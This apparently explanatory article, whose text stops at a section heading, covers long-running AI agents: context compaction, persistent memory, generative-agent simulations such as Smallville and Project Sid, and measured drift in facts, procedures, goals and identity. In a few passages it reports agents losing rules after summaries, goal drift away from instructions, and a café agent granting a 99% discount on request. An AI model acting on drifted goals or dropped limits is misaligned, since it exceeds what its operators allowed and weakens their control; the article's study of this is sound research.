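# Short agent simulations and agents that run for months

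## Short simulations and long-running agents

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it use tools, see the results and act again. Since 2023 researchers have placed groups of these agents in simulated towns and game worlds and watched them make plans, pass on news and divide up work. Such simulations usually last a few hours, or a few days of simulated time. Companies and research groups now also run agents for weeks or months on tasks that affect the outside world, and these agents keep notes from one day to the next. Much of the evidence on how agents behave in groups still comes from the short simulations, including the evidence on whether copies of one model stay alike or develop different characters.

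### The parts of an agent

The model is the part of an agent that does not change. It is a very large set of numbers fixed by training, and in ordinary operation nothing the agent does alters them. Two copies of one model are therefore still identical after three months, unless the operator has swapped in a newer version. If they behave differently by then, the difference comes from the text they have read or from the element of chance in how a model picks its words.

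That text reaches the model through the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and schedule. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In its example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model then requests a command that prints the README. It cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it and adds both the model's request and the printed file to the end of the prompt.

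That is one turn: a single reading of the context, then a single action or message. For the next turn the harness sends the whole prompt again, now somewhat longer, and the cycle goes on until the model writes a message to the user where it might have asked for another tool. (Bolin himself uses "turn" more widely, for everything between the user's request and that final message, which can take in hundreds of tool calls.)

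The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can read at one time, and the model's own output counts against that limit. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for recent Claude models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and 200,000 for older ones. Even within the limit, a model recalls details less accurately as the amount of text grows, a problem engineers call context rot.

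### A day in which the text runs out

Suppose an agent has to move a large body of code to a new system. At first, its context holds little besides its instructions and the request. Then it fills up with files, error messages, test results and the agent's own remarks. When the token count crosses a threshold, the harness compacts the conversation by having the model summarize it and then opening a new context window that starts from the summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The summary keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs but drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

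From then on, the agent knows what it did that morning only from its own summary. If the summary leaves out the reason for an odd-looking decision, the agent may not know in the afternoon that there was a reason. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it is difficult to know which tokens future turns will need, so the system it describes keeps a complete log of events outside the context window. A new harness can resume from this log after a crash. The agent can also look up earlier events in it, but the log doesn't fill gaps in the summary unless the agent checks it.

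The summary is lost when the session ends. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every session starts with a fresh context by default. To resume its work in a later session, the agent relies on persistent memory, which consists of notes, summaries or logs that the harness stores outside the context window and the agent reads back. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the agent create, read, update and delete text files in a memory directory. Claude has played Pokémon using notes like these. It kept tallies over thousands of game steps, maps of places it had explored and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents. After each context reset, it read the notes and continued training in the game that lasted hours.

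Notes of this sort get messy. Over many sessions they collect duplicates, contradictions and stale entries, and Anthropic's *Dreams* offers a remedy: a separate job rereads the memory files together with transcripts of past sessions and writes a new, tidier set, with fresh insights added. This is a form of reflection, a step in which an agent rereads its memories and writes conclusions that it will use later. (A mistake that enters during such a rewrite can of course stay for good.)

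The harness shapes long-run behaviour as much as the notes do. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish tasks as it neared its context limit, so they added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush in the same harness, and the resets no longer served a purpose. Findings about how agents perform over long runs therefore apply to the model and harness together.

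### Smallville

Reflection in this sense goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which became the model for later simulations. The researchers built a small town called Smallville, in the style of The Sims, and let 25 agents live in it. The original paper gives the length as two full days of game time, though later papers give other figures, such as the one to seven simulated days listed in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). All 25 agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. At the start, they differed in their one-paragraph biographies, which covered their job, their family and what they thought of the neighbours. Simulated worlds inhabited by language-model agents with personas and memories have been called generative-agent simulations ever since.

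Each agent had a memory stream, a list in plain English of everything it had done or seen, with times attached. The stream soon outgrew the context window. Before each decision the harness therefore scored every memory and passed on only the highest-ranking ones that fitted:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. Cleaning up a room gets a 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The harness rescaled all three scores to between 0 and 1, and Park and colleagues set every weight α to 1.

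The raw recency score is multiplied by 0.995 each game hour, so it takes almost six game days to halve, about three times the length of the whole run. Smallville's agents never had to rank memories that were months old. The decay also restarts each time a memory is retrieved, so a memory that an agent keeps using stays fresh however long ago the event was. This hardly matters over two days, but over months it could determine which memories an agent keeps retrieving.

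Reflection began whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model read the agent's 100 latest records and proposed three questions about them. The harness retrieved memories relevant to each question, and the model drew conclusions and cited the records behind them. These conclusions went into the stream as memories, so later reflections could build on them. In one example, a student agent called Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met constantly but only in passing. With reflection, he picked Maria, because the stream now held the conclusion that they both cared about research.

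Planning kept agents from repeating activities they had just finished. A model that chooses Klaus's next action from the time of day alone will send him to lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1. So each agent first sketched its day in five to eight blocks, then broke the blocks into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At every time step, it observed its surroundings and either kept to the plan or reacted and made a new one.

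Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the two days about themselves, their memories and their plans, and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. The full design scored 29.89 on TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used for chess players. It scored 26.88 without reflection, 25.64 without reflection or planning, and 21.21 without access to the memory stream. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay and answered in character scored 22.95, though Park and colleagues meant them as a check on basic competence, not as the best that people can do.

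The other evaluation covered the whole town. At the start, only Isabella knew that she planned to hold a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam knew that he planned to run for mayor. Two days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, the number who knew of each other had risen from about 50 to about 222. Of the 12 agents besides Isabella who knew about the party, five came, three had conflicts, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. One agent, Tom, remembered what he meant to discuss at the party but was unsure whether there was one, because the system had retrieved one memory but not the other.

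Park and colleagues wanted to know whether such characters are believable, and these are good results for that question. The researchers call their timescale "relatively short" and ask for longer studies. Longer runs were difficult partly because simulating two game days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

### Project Sid

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) applied the idea in the game Minecraft, with much larger groups. They built agents at the company Altera whose modules for memory, goals, speech and social awareness run at the same time, while a central module makes the decisions. They did this partly because earlier agents tended to get stuck. For example, an agent playing a villager may be eating nothing but answer "a bagel" when someone asks what it is eating. That answer then enters its later prompts, so the agent stops looking for food.

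The simulations had many agents but ran for only a few hours. Fifty agents with distinct personalities lived together for a little over four hours, or 12 days in the game, and 500 agents ran for two and a half hours. Only some processes levelled off in that time. In a four-hour run with 49 agents, the number of different items the group had collected levelled off at around 320, a third of what the game contains. In the 500-agent world, 20 agents played priests of a parody religion, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours, so it is unknown how far the religion would have spread.

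In an experiment directly relevant to copies, Ahn and colleagues started thirty agents in the same place with the same traits and the same goal, to build an efficient village. Within 20 minutes the agents had become farmers, miners, guards, engineers and blacksmiths, and most kept their role for the rest of the run. When the researchers removed the social modules, the agents all resembled one another and no role lasted.

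So copies can take on distinct roles very quickly. But the prompt that generated each agent's goals every five to ten seconds included a summary of what the others were doing, so an agent could see that another was already farming. That looks like a division of labour, which a team of identical workers could settle in a morning. It doesn't show whether the farmer would still be farming after a month, or would develop its own way of farming.

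### What months of running could change

A persistent deployment is an agent that its operator keeps running for weeks or months, with memory carried forward, on tasks with outside effects. One example is the AI Village, a group of agents that has been working since 2025. Persistent deployments differ from Smallville in more than length. Smallville's agents added to their memory streams and never deleted anything, whereas a deployed agent may rewrite its notes many times. An operator can also reset a simulated town to its starting state, but can't recall an email that a deployed agent has sent.

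Whether copies of one model look alike or take on distinct roles in a short simulation may not show how they would behave after running for months. In Smallville, the shared model made the characters polite and agreeable whatever their biographies said, and Mei greeted her own husband with formal courtesies. But conversations also changed at least one agent. Isabella, who rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, had picked up other agents' interests by the end and professed a strong interest in literature. The simulation covered two days, which is too short to tell whether the shared model or the conversations would have the stronger effect. Akkil and colleagues raise the same worry about tests in general. A small bias in how a model uses tools or takes risks may look harmless in an hour-long test, then compound through the agent's memory and its neighbours' reactions.

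Longer runs may change an agent's competence, its conduct or the similarity between copies, and any of these can change without the others. Competence is whether the agent can still do its job, for instance finish a migration, keep accounts straight or notice that it has already tried something. Conduct is how it behaves while doing the job, including whether it tells the truth and follows its instructions. An agent can become very good at a job while its conduct gets worse. Two copies can also lose competence in exactly the same way and remain as similar as before.

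Similarity is the hardest of these to measure because it takes at least two agents and some idea of how much they would differ anyway. Park and colleagues tested the town without reflection or planning by switching off those memories at the interview stage. They did not run the town again, because fresh runs would have diverged into different states and been hard to compare. If two runs of the same town diverge within two days, a difference between two copies of an agent after three months means little until someone has checked how much they differed in the first week.

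## Measuring how long a run is

Researchers measure the length of a run in weeks or months of real time, but also in simulated days, turns the agent takes, tokens it processes, times its context is replaced and outside events it meets. These counts can differ by a factor of several hundred, and each is relevant to a different kind of change.

### Six measures

Calendar time is time in the real world, and it is the only clock in a live run. It governs changes that reach an agent from outside, such as the operator swapping the model or a news story bringing in a crowd of customers. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), by Andon Labs, a company that puts agents in charge of small businesses, describes four stations, each run by a different model. The run lasted six months, according to the title of The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*.

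Simulated time is the date inside an artificial world. It controls whatever the software ties to that date, such as seasonal demand, delivery times or the fading of old memories in Smallville. In Emergence World, a simulated town, Akkil and colleagues matched simulated time to calendar time by setting the town to New York time and feeding it live weather and news. Most simulations run much faster than calendar time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each tool the agent uses moves the clock forward by 5, 25 or 75 minutes, or by 5 hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. Most runs took five to ten real hours.

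The number of turns limits how far a small error can compound and how often chance can make two copies diverge, because each turn adds more of the model's own words to its context. Backlund and Petersson capped their runs at 2,000 messages and let the number of simulated days vary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run used 1,076 messages over about 18 days, or 60 a day. The longest run by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, used at most 2,000 messages over 222 days, or at most about nine a day. The second run covered about twelve times as many simulated days as the first with less than twice as many messages.

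The number of tokens processed measures how much text passes through the model, which mostly determines what a run costs. It overstates how much has happened to the agent, because it counts much of the same history again at every turn. A Vending-Bench run consumed about 25 million tokens, although the agent never saw more than the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at once. Published token counts can also be ambiguous. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor benchmark, reports 60 to 100 million tokens "in output" for 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If the model wrote all of those tokens, it would average at least 10,000 per message, so the figure probably includes text that the model only read.

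The number of context replacements matters most for memory, because the agent continues from a summary or notes after each one. This number is hard to find, and it barely applies to some designs. Vending-Bench, for example, gradually drops the oldest text, while Emergence World assembles a new prompt every turn from stored memories and summaries.

Outside events are things that happen to the agent that neither it nor the run's designer wrote. They determine how varied the agent's experience is, and so how many different situations it has to adapt to. Project Vend, in which Anthropic took the vending business from simulation into the physical world, had outside events because its customers were real people.

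### Seven hundred hours, or seventy

A total across repeated runs can make each run look longer than it was. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put fifty agents on a closed social network and ran the same world ten times. The abstract gives a total of 700 hours. But the methods section describes "~700 simulated world-hours" with eleven checkpoints across 65 hours, and a reader could take the 700 to mean hours for each world.

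The 700 hours are the total for all ten runs, so each run lasted about 70 hours. This fits the other figures, since the last checkpoint that all ten worlds share is hour 65 and the network statistics use a shared span of 56 hours. These also appear to be real hours, because the experiment's timeline shows the worlds reaching hour 65 in real processing time.

No agent in the main experiment had more than about three days of history. Ten repeats show which results recur, but not what a fifty-agent world looks like after a month. Each Vending-Bench 2 score likewise averages five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores. Those runs total five simulated years, but no agent in them has more than one year of history.

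### The runs side by side

The table gives the length of one run unless otherwise noted. A dash marks a missing figure. Counts of context replacements are missing for every entry, so the tokens column gives the context window size where known.

| Run | Calendar time | Simulated time | Turns | Tokens | Outside events | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | several days | 2 days | — | — | none | Park and colleagues |
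| Project Sid | 2.5 to just over 4 hours | 12 game days in the four-hour run | — | — | none | Ahn and colleagues |
| Vending-Bench | 5–10 hours | up to 222 days | up to 2,000 messages | about 25 million; window of 30,000 | simulated customers and suppliers | Backlund and Petersson |
| Vending-Bench 2 | — | 1 year | 3,000–6,000 messages | 60–100 million | scripted disruptions | Andon Labs |
| Emergence World | 15 days | 15 days | 70,489 actions across five worlds | — | live news, weather and internet | Akkil and colleagues |
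| Fifty-agent worlds | about 70 hours | same as calendar | — | window of 65,536 | none | Alisch and colleagues |
| Radio stations | about 6 months | none | — | — | listeners and sponsors | The Decoder |
| Project Vend | — | none | — | — | real customers | Anthropic |
| AI Village | since 2025 | none | — | — | tasks with outside effects | — |

The gaps are largest for the live deployments, whose length is easier to state in months than in turns. Calendar time is a poor guide to turns, even when everything else looks the same. Emergence World had ten agents in each of its five worlds, so its 70,489 actions average about 1,400 per agent. But one agent, Kade, took 1,826 actions in one world and 4,122 in another, with the same model and role but with different neighbours.

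### Converting a simulated year into turns

In a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) lists 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide. He adds that Claude made the graph and that he has not surveyed every benchmark. Over a simulated year, 2,000 turns average between five and six a day. The figure of 3,000 to 6,000 messages can also be right if one turn usually produces more than one message, such as a tool request and the tool's reply.

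Now take a radio agent that speaks every few minutes for months. Suppose it speaks every five minutes, day and night, and that each announcement takes a single turn. A day has 1,440 minutes, so:

turns = days × 1,440 ÷ minutes between turns

One turn every five minutes makes 288 turns a day. The radio agent passes the simulated year's 2,000 turns on its seventh day, and after 180 days it has taken 51,840, about 26 times as many. If it speaks only every ten minutes, it takes two weeks to reach 2,000 turns and ends with about 13 times as many. Even if all 6,000 messages in the simulated year count as turns, the five-minute agent passes that total in three weeks.

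The number of context replacements follows from the same figures. If each turn adds 500 tokens of new text and the window holds 200,000, the window fills up every 400 turns, ignoring the space that instructions and summaries take up. The context is then replaced five times in the simulated year and about 130 times in the six months of radio. The 500 tokens are an assumption, and a different figure would change both totals but not their ratio of 26.

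A simulated year may therefore give an agent far less experience than a real year would. More turns don't always mean more experience either, because many of them can be nearly the same. A radio agent's fifty thousand song introductions can be very much alike, while a vending agent may meet a dishonest supplier, a late delivery and an angry customer within a hundred turns. The radio agent has many more chances to slip into a habit, but the vending agent may well face more new problems per turn.

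### What compressed time leaves out

A simulation contains only the kinds of event that somebody thought to put in. Andon Labs based the disruptions in Vending-Bench 2 on its experience with real machines, including suppliers who switch the goods, trusted suppliers who go out of business and customers who demand costly refunds. A designer can add such events once they have happened to someone, but it is much harder to anticipate new ones. Petersson recounts, for example, that a customer asked the agent running a Stockholm café for a 99% discount and got it.

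Compressed time also reduces the number of turns an agent takes while it waits for a result. At the average pace of Vending-Bench 2, a three-day delivery lasts about 16 turns, so the order is probably still in the agent's context when the goods arrive. A radio agent with a turn every five minutes takes 864 turns while it waits three days for a sponsor to reply. On the assumptions above, the harness has replaced its context twice by then, and the agent will know why it wrote to the sponsor only if it made a note.

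Operators also change the model and the job over time. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the café for a few months before Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5. Publicity around the opening had brought in unusual demand while Gemini was in charge, so comparing the café's accounts before and after the switch does not isolate the effect of the new model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the office machine grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year.

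Alisch and colleagues ran their main experiment on a model they hosted themselves, partly because companies update commercial models without notice. They considered that a problem even for a comparison that lasts days, and it is presumably a bigger one over six months.

### A year in the greenhouse

Slow consequences are easier to simulate than the rest. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gives agents four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. The agent chooses six settings for each crop, covering temperature, carbon dioxide, light and ventilation, and cannot change them after planting. A crop takes 180 days, so there is time for about two rounds. The agent can destroy a crop early but gets nothing for it, and it learns the profit only when the crop is finished. At the end it recommends one set of settings, which a hidden evaluator scores on three years of weather the agent has not seen.

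The agent can skip a month with a single command, but a bad planting still blocks a compartment for half the year unless the agent gives up the crop. The consequence unfolds slowly relative to the number of decisions the agent has left, without a real year having to pass. Each campaign covered two versions of the year, one with sensor readings during growth and one without. A campaign took 61 to 84 model calls on average and cost five to eight US cents. A single version therefore needs perhaps 30 to 50 calls, about as many turns as the five-minute radio agent takes in three or four hours. With so few calls, an error in the agent's notes has little chance to compound.

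Ding and Feng tested three low-cost models on 48 simulated sites. With sensor readings available, the models' recommendations earned between 28.02 and 29.62 euros per square metre. A standard grower's setting earned 29.34 with no experiments. A numerical optimiser earned 33.62, though it started from the grower's setting, which the models did not have.

In 94 to 100% of the campaigns with sensor readings, the models planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so the readings could not influence the next planting. One model skipped from day 150 to day 180 to let its crops finish, although two compartments stood empty. The optimiser planted in mid-season, but the readings did not improve its result either. Waiting for the final figures may have been good enough in this task. The greenhouse model failed a check against real temperature and humidity data, and the models' gap to the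 optimiser narrowed when Ding and Feng assumed more heat exchange between neighbouring spaces. Their results are better evidence of how these models schedule slow experiments than of how they would run a real greenhouse.

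## How memory carries small changes forward

An agent that runs for months acts largely on text it wrote itself. It writes a note, and a later summary shortens the note or merges it with others. The harness brings the result back into the context window, and the agent acts on it and writes a new note about what it did.

Suppose an agent that runs a shop gets a delivery two days late and makes a note of it. A summary that night shortens this to "unreliable supplier". A week later the harness retrieves the summary, the agent orders from someone else, and its next note records that it avoided an unreliable supplier. The mistake is now hard to correct, because the agent no longer orders from that supplier and so can't see whether later deliveries would arrive on time.

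### Where an error gets in

An error can enter as soon as the agent writes something down. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that two memory systems had written about long conversations. About a fifth went beyond what the conversations supported, even after a wider search for evidence. One conversation contains two separate details, that Sharon Brown hopes to found a sports academy and that she has a supportive social network. In the resulting note, she is already building the academy with her network's backing. Each piece of the note has a source, which makes the error hard to catch. When Liu and Zhao had models vet notes before storage, the models let through 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones.

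Summaries also lose information. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test that compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts in Claude's context into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Asked about 20 of the facts, Claude answered eight correctly and reported that it no longer had the other twelve. An agent that detects that a fact is missing can at least look for it.

A rule missing from a summary is harder to notice. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), programming agents rebuilt two existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original or wrapped around it. The rules appeared only in the first message. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real sessions with users, summaries dropped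 instructions on how to work, or on what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found that agents stayed within their limits after a summary as long as the summary repeated those limits.

Retrieval can leave something out, as it did with Tom and the party in Smallville, or bring back a false note. In Liu and Zhao's tests, a retrieved note that the conversation did not support led to a false answer in 100% of cases with the model Gemma and 96.2% with Qwen.

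Deleting a false note may not be enough once the agent has acted on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A faulty lesson shapes what the agent does, the harness stores a record of those actions, and a later summary of the record produces the same lesson. If someone deleted the words "unreliable supplier", the shop agent's order history would still show it avoiding that supplier.

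Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that used each lesson for one task and then discarded it, keeping only the raw records of what they had done. Discarding lessons worked better in all four settings. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time without stored lessons and 26.7% with them. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded 96.0% of the time without them and 92.7% with them. The direct evidence that agents reproduce earlier errors is weaker, because it consists of associations between earlier and later lessons. Wang and colleagues don't claim that agents with stored lessons must get worse.

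### Drift in facts, procedures and goals

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework, SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory), and distinguish several kinds of drift. In semantic drift, stored facts gradually become distorted. In their example, a record that a user likes mildly spicy food becomes, after a few summaries, a record that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. In procedural drift, a poor way of working becomes fixed. An agent might find a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program, store it as the method and never look for a better one. In goal drift, biases that have built up in the agent's memory move its behaviour away from its original instructions.

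An operator would have to check for each of these differently. A stored fact can be compared with a record of what the user wrote. That doesn't work for a procedure, because the agent did use the workaround, so the record will match. The original instructions for a goal are usually still available, but the operator has to compare them with the agent's actions as well as its notes.

Lam and colleagues define semantic drift after T updates as a distance:

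δ(M_T, K_true) = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K_true))

M_T is the agent's current memory, and K_true is an ideal, accurate record. In practice, an unedited log of raw observations would stand in for K_true. E is an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. sim is the cosine of the angle between the lists for M_T and K_true, treated as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the similarity is 1 and the drift is 0. A similarity of 0.95 gives a drift of 0.05.

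This measure gives one number for the whole memory, so it can miss a small change that matters a great deal. A long summary that omits "wait for approval before deploying" may score almost the same as one that includes it, while a harmless change of style throughout may score worse. A correct update can also count as drift. If a customer moves house, the log contains both addresses, and a memory that keeps only the new one may end up further from the log. The measure compares only text, so it can't show whether the agent behaves differently. Lam and colleagues offer the framework as a design and report no experiments with it.

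### Fifty rewrites

Suppose each rewrite keeps any given fact with probability 0.98, independently of the other facts and of earlier rewrites. Then

share of facts surviving n rewrites = 0.98ⁿ

About 92% of the facts survive four rewrites, half survive about 34, and only 36% survive 50. Under the earlier assumptions about the radio agent, the harness replaces its context about 130 times in six months, which would leave 7% of the facts. The five replacements in the simulated year would leave 90%.

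If the harness keeps the original log unchanged and restores the summary from it after every tenth rewrite, the share of surviving facts never falls below 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, however long the run lasts. An instruction file that the harness puts into every prompt fully protects only the facts it contains. If it holds 20 of 100 facts, the agent has those 20 plus whatever survives of the other 80.

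| Rewrites | Summary only | Lowest point with a return to the log every 10 rewrites | Summary plus a file holding 20% of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% | 49% |
| 130 | 7% | 82% | 26% |

Lam and colleagues give a general version of the argument. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites add at most T × ε. Reconciling the memory with the log every N rewrites keeps the limit on total error near N × ε, even when T is very large. They assume that reconciliation works, apart from some remaining error that doesn't grow with the length of the run, so this lower limit depends on whether an agent can reconcile reliably.

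A small experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) also supports this. An agent read a long document with twelve facts spread through it, working in chunks and periodically compacting its working memory. When it could still retrieve the originals, it recalled about 95% of the facts regardless of how often it had compacted. When each summary overwrote its memory, it recalled between 33% and 56%, and it recalled the least when it compacted most often.

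Real losses vary more from one summary to the next than the formula suggests. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the rules were left after ten summaries. If every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, as the first did, under 2% would have been left, so the nine later summaries must have kept roughly 93% each on average. Perhaps a rule that makes it into the first summary tends to get copied into the next.

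The formula also leaves out facts that survive in a distorted form. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated rewriting and measured the share that put an event at the wrong time. That share rose from 8.4% when the notes were first written to 69.7% by the fourth round with Gemma, and from 7.0% to 91.1% with Qwen. This is far more damage than a 2% loss per rewrite would do. Liu and Zhao don't claim that rewriting caused the increase, because the set of notes and some settings also changed between rounds.

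A log only helps if the agent reads it. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full context to a file before each summary and telling the agent where the file was. This did not improve scores on any of their benchmarks, and the score of one older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on reproducing research papers. An agent has little reason to search a log for a rule it doesn't know it has lost. An instruction file avoids this problem when the harness supplies its text every time, but someone has to decide in advance what belongs in it.

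### When more experience makes an agent worse

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on procedures. It used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model went through the puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions provided, and updated a set of written lessons after each. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles when using the lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons.

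The solutions were correct throughout, so the damage came from the repeated updating. Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update and measured accuracy after 400 steps in a longer stream of puzzles:

| What happened at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing lessons rewritten | 43.2% |
| New lessons added, old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Lessons added or deleted, none rewritten | 64.0% |
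| New lessons added, old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Raw records kept, no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons helped a lot, which suggests that early mistakes were affecting how the model understood later puzzles. Deleting lessons helped too. In a simulated web shop, removing one stored routine raised the success rate, because the routine had led the agent to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought something.

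Memory often helped agents before it harmed them. Zhang and colleagues gave four stronger agents full control over their own notes, and all four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory. A test that ended at the peak would have missed the decline.

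Other experiments found little or no harm from frequent summaries. Salle and colleagues varied how full the context had to be before the harness summarized it. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run at the lowest setting and two or fewer at the highest. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about the same regardless of the setting. Salle and colleagues think this is because the benchmarks have a fixed goal and the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that compaction slightly reduced the accuracy of data-analysis agents, by 3.3 percentage points on runs with very large prompts, while halving the number of tokens on those runs.

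*CompAct-Bench* (2026) found much larger losses with a harsher test. It used tasks that an agent reliably solved before compaction, then cut the context to a tenth of its length. The agent then completed between 46.0% and 68.5% of the tasks, depending on which model did the cutting. So a short summary can be very damaging when the agent can't easily recover what it left out. For an agent that runs for months, I expect finished work to be safer than the rules and reasons behind it, because the work usually exists outside the summary.

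### Agents that edit their own identity

An agent's description of itself can also go through this cycle. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) puts 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they die if they run out of water. Each agent has a file that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The original never changes, but the agent can edit a copy during reflection, which begins at an importance threshold, as in Smallville. The agent then sees both versions, along with some of its most important memories, and decides whether to revise the copy.

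Ng and colleagues ran this world for 40 ticks at each of three thresholds, where a tick is one round in which every living agent takes an action. A threshold of 40 led to five revisions, with the first coming at tick 18.6 on average. A threshold of 80 led to two, at tick 27 on average. A threshold of 150 led to one, at tick 35, so a 20-tick run at that threshold would have had none. The model and the starting characters were the same each time, so the amount of identity change depended heavily on a setting in the harness.

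These are very small numbers. Only eight of the 75 agents revised their files, and each threshold had a single run with one random seed. Deaths also complicate the comparison, because dead agents can't revise anything, and between 10 and 17 of the 25 agents survived in each run.

In an earlier set of nine runs, lasting up to 300 ticks, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception, such as Seraveth's "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Such language may reflect growing self-knowledge, but it may also come from the reflection prompt, which has agents compare their old and current selves, or from the model's training. Ng and colleagues have not yet run the same world with agents that have no assigned personas, which would help separate these explanations. A new boundary in the file also doesn't show that the agent acts differently, because the software doesn't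 enforce it.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its stated identity stays stable. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Over 18-turn conversations, the models' self-descriptions stayed stable, but observers saw the personas become less pronounced. Checking only the identity file would miss a change like this.

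Much of this drift may not accumulate. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) cites Lu and colleagues' finding that identity drift depends largely on the current input. It also cites a benchmark of 23 models in long coding sessions, where compaction did not reliably reset a drifting persona but a single reminder text did. If the current input matters most, an odd week of customer messages could change an agent's manner more than the preceding months had, and the change might fade when the messages stop. It would last longer if the agent had written the new manner into its notes.

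### The 73 interactions in *Agent Drift*

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives a much more definite account of when drift begins, but its figures come from a simulation model of 847 workflows, not from observations of deployed agents. In the simulation, detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems have a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The model imitates the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and the expert labels that mark answers as correct are also synthetic.

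Rath scores each workflow on a stability index with 12 components, including how consistent its answers are, which tools it uses and how often a person has to step in. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. In the method section, Rath defines drift as the index staying below 0.75 for three windows in a row, but he calculates the median of 73 interactions with a looser cutoff of 0.85. Each window covers 50 interactions, and a quarter of the simulated workflows had crossed the looser cutoff by interaction 52, almost as soon as there was a full window to score.

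The limitations section adds to the confusion by describing the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, observed for up to 18 months, but the method section makes clear that both the workflows and the months are simulated. The index may still be a useful list of things to monitor. The figure of 73 shows how quickly drift appears under Rath's assumptions, so an operator shouldn't use it to decide when to check a real agent. Lam and colleagues cite the same paper for their goal drift category, so that category has less evidence than the distortion of facts or procedures.

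Observations of real agents over several weeks are harder to find. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes one agent that worked for a single operator over 23 days, 19 of them active. Its harness adds records to a permanent log without overwriting old ones, and always keeps the text describing the agent's identity in the context. The agent once noticed that its activity totals looked wrong. Because the log still held the original records of individual cycles, the agent could compare the totals with them, and it found a bug in its own logging.

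Brady did not measure whether the agent drifted or compare it with a second agent that had an ordinary memory. The software includes a drift detector, but Brady has not evaluated it. The software also lowers the confidence attached to each stored fact by half every 30 days, but the run ended before any fact's confidence had fallen that far.

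## Vending businesses in simulation and in real offices

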